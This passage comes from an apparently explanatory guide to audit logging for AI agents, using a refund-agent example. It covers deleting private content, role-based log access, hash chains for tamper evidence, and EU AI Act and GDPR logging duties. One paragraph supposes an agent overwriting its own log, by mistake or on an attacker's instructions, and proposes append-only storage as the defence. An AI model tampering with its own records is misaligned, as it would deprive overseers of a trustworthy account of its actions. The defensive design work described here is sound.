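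This design makes it harder to erase a single event, because the software can regenerate the event's deleted key from the batch key. The company has to delete the encrypted text and every backup of it, or re-encrypt the other events and then destroy the batch key. If it expects many deletion requests, it could instead give each customer a separate random key and destroy that key on request. Separate keys still don't fully solve the problem when one email contains information about several people.

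### Access and retention

The shop could set access to the logs by role:

| Role | Access |
|---|---|
| Engineer on normal duty | Spans without private content |
| Engineer investigating a failure | Content of the affected runs, for one day, with a recorded reason |
| Privacy officer | The table that links pseudonyms to people |
| Refund agent | Permission to add records, but not to read, change or delete them |

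These limits weaken if most investigations require private content, because managers will start approving every request. The shop should therefore record who opened which run and review that record. It should also count a judge model as a reader of private content. If another company runs the judge, judging 5% of runs means sending that company the private content of those runs.

Deleting content early limits how much an intruder can steal, but it also removes evidence the team may need to answer a late query. Private data can remain after the time limit in backups and in failed runs saved as test cases. Before saving a test case, an engineer should replace the real customer with an invented one and confirm that the run still fails.

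Sampling traces doesn't necessarily reduce how much private data is stored either. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation call the content-upload hook even for runs whose spans the sampler drops. The private store could then accumulate text that no span refers to, so it needs its own deletion schedule.

### Hash chains

An agent that can edit files on its server might overwrite its own log, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. A company in a dispute may also be tempted to alter its records to help its case. To protect the log from the agent, the software should send each record immediately to a store under a separate account, where the agent's credentials only let it add records. Whoever controls that store could still change the records, but a hash chain makes changes detectable.

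In a hash chain, the software computes a hash from each record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || record_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of text. The first record has no predecessor, so the system in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed text "GENESIS" instead. With short, invented hashes, three records from the refund run would give:

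```
h0 = "GENESIS"

record 1: search passed on policy version 3
h1 = H(h0 || record 1) = 4f1a

record 2: policy module approved $120
h2 = H(h1 || record 2) = 9c07

record 3: payment tool paid $120
h3 = H(h2 || record 3) = d25e
```

If an employee later changes "version 3" to "version 4" in record 1, a program that recomputes the first hash gets 71b8 instead of 4f1a and reports the mismatch. If the employee also changes the stored h1 to 71b8, h2 no longer matches. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash, which produces a different h3. Anyone who kept the original h3, d25e, can then prove that the log has changed.

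Unless someone outside the employee's control kept that value, the edit will go unnoticed. The employee could also delete record 3 unnoticed, because the first two records would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity checks for AI agents, therefore recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else. The shop could email both to its accountant every evening, which would leave only the current day's records unprotected.

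Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last record, because no later hash could reveal a change there. Their full system also publishes a combined hash for each batch of 100 events on a public blockchain. The full system detected every change, as well as an internally consistent second version of the log.

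The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing the hashes would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage and a hash chain sufficient for audits within one company. A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations are in dispute and haven't agreed in advance on someone to hold the hashes.

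### What a hash chain can't prove

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record since an outside party received a later hash, but not that the record was true in the first place. If a tool reports a payment that never went through, the chain will preserve the false report. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can also add false records from then on, and the chain will still pass verification.

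The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If the logging code never recorded a payment, the chain has no gap, so the shop still needs the payment provider's list of refunds.

Removing a record breaks a hash chain, but a system can erase a record's private content without removing the record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that computes the chain from a hash of the private content instead of the encrypted content itself. The system can then erase the content, keep the record of the decision, and add a new record of the erasure. Someone could still work out a short value, such as a phone number, by hashing guesses. The software can prevent this by adding random text to the value before hashing it and deleting that text along with the content.

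### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

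For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. The Act doesn't require hash chains either.

According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep its logs for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply such systems. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control and allow a different period where other laws, especially data-protection law, require it.

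None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

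The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system. But if the shop serves customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the agent's logs. The shop may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and must not keep it longer than necessary. Customers can ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, ask the shop to delete it.

For high-risk systems, the GDPR and the AI Act partly conflict. The GDPR lets a company refuse to delete data that it must keep by law, so a customer can't force it to erase a log that the AI Act requires. But this exception covers only the required data, and the AI Act doesn't specify exactly which data that is.

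If a system that screens job applicants logs only "rejected", nobody can check whether it discriminated. But logging every full application may store far more personal data than that check requires. The company has to choose which inputs to keep and be ready to justify the choice. A reasonable design would keep the event records and the facts behind each decision for at least six months, and delete the rest of the application sooner.

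### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards should eventually make these choices easier, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lists the delay in preparing standards as one reason companies have found the AI Act harder to comply with than expected. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025.

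Bindschaedler and colleagues also describe a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The proposal defines a common format for agents' audit records, with a hash chain and optional digital signatures. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the organisation adopts it. OpenTelemetry's conventions are further along in practice, but they cover the names and structure of the data, not what a company must keep by law.
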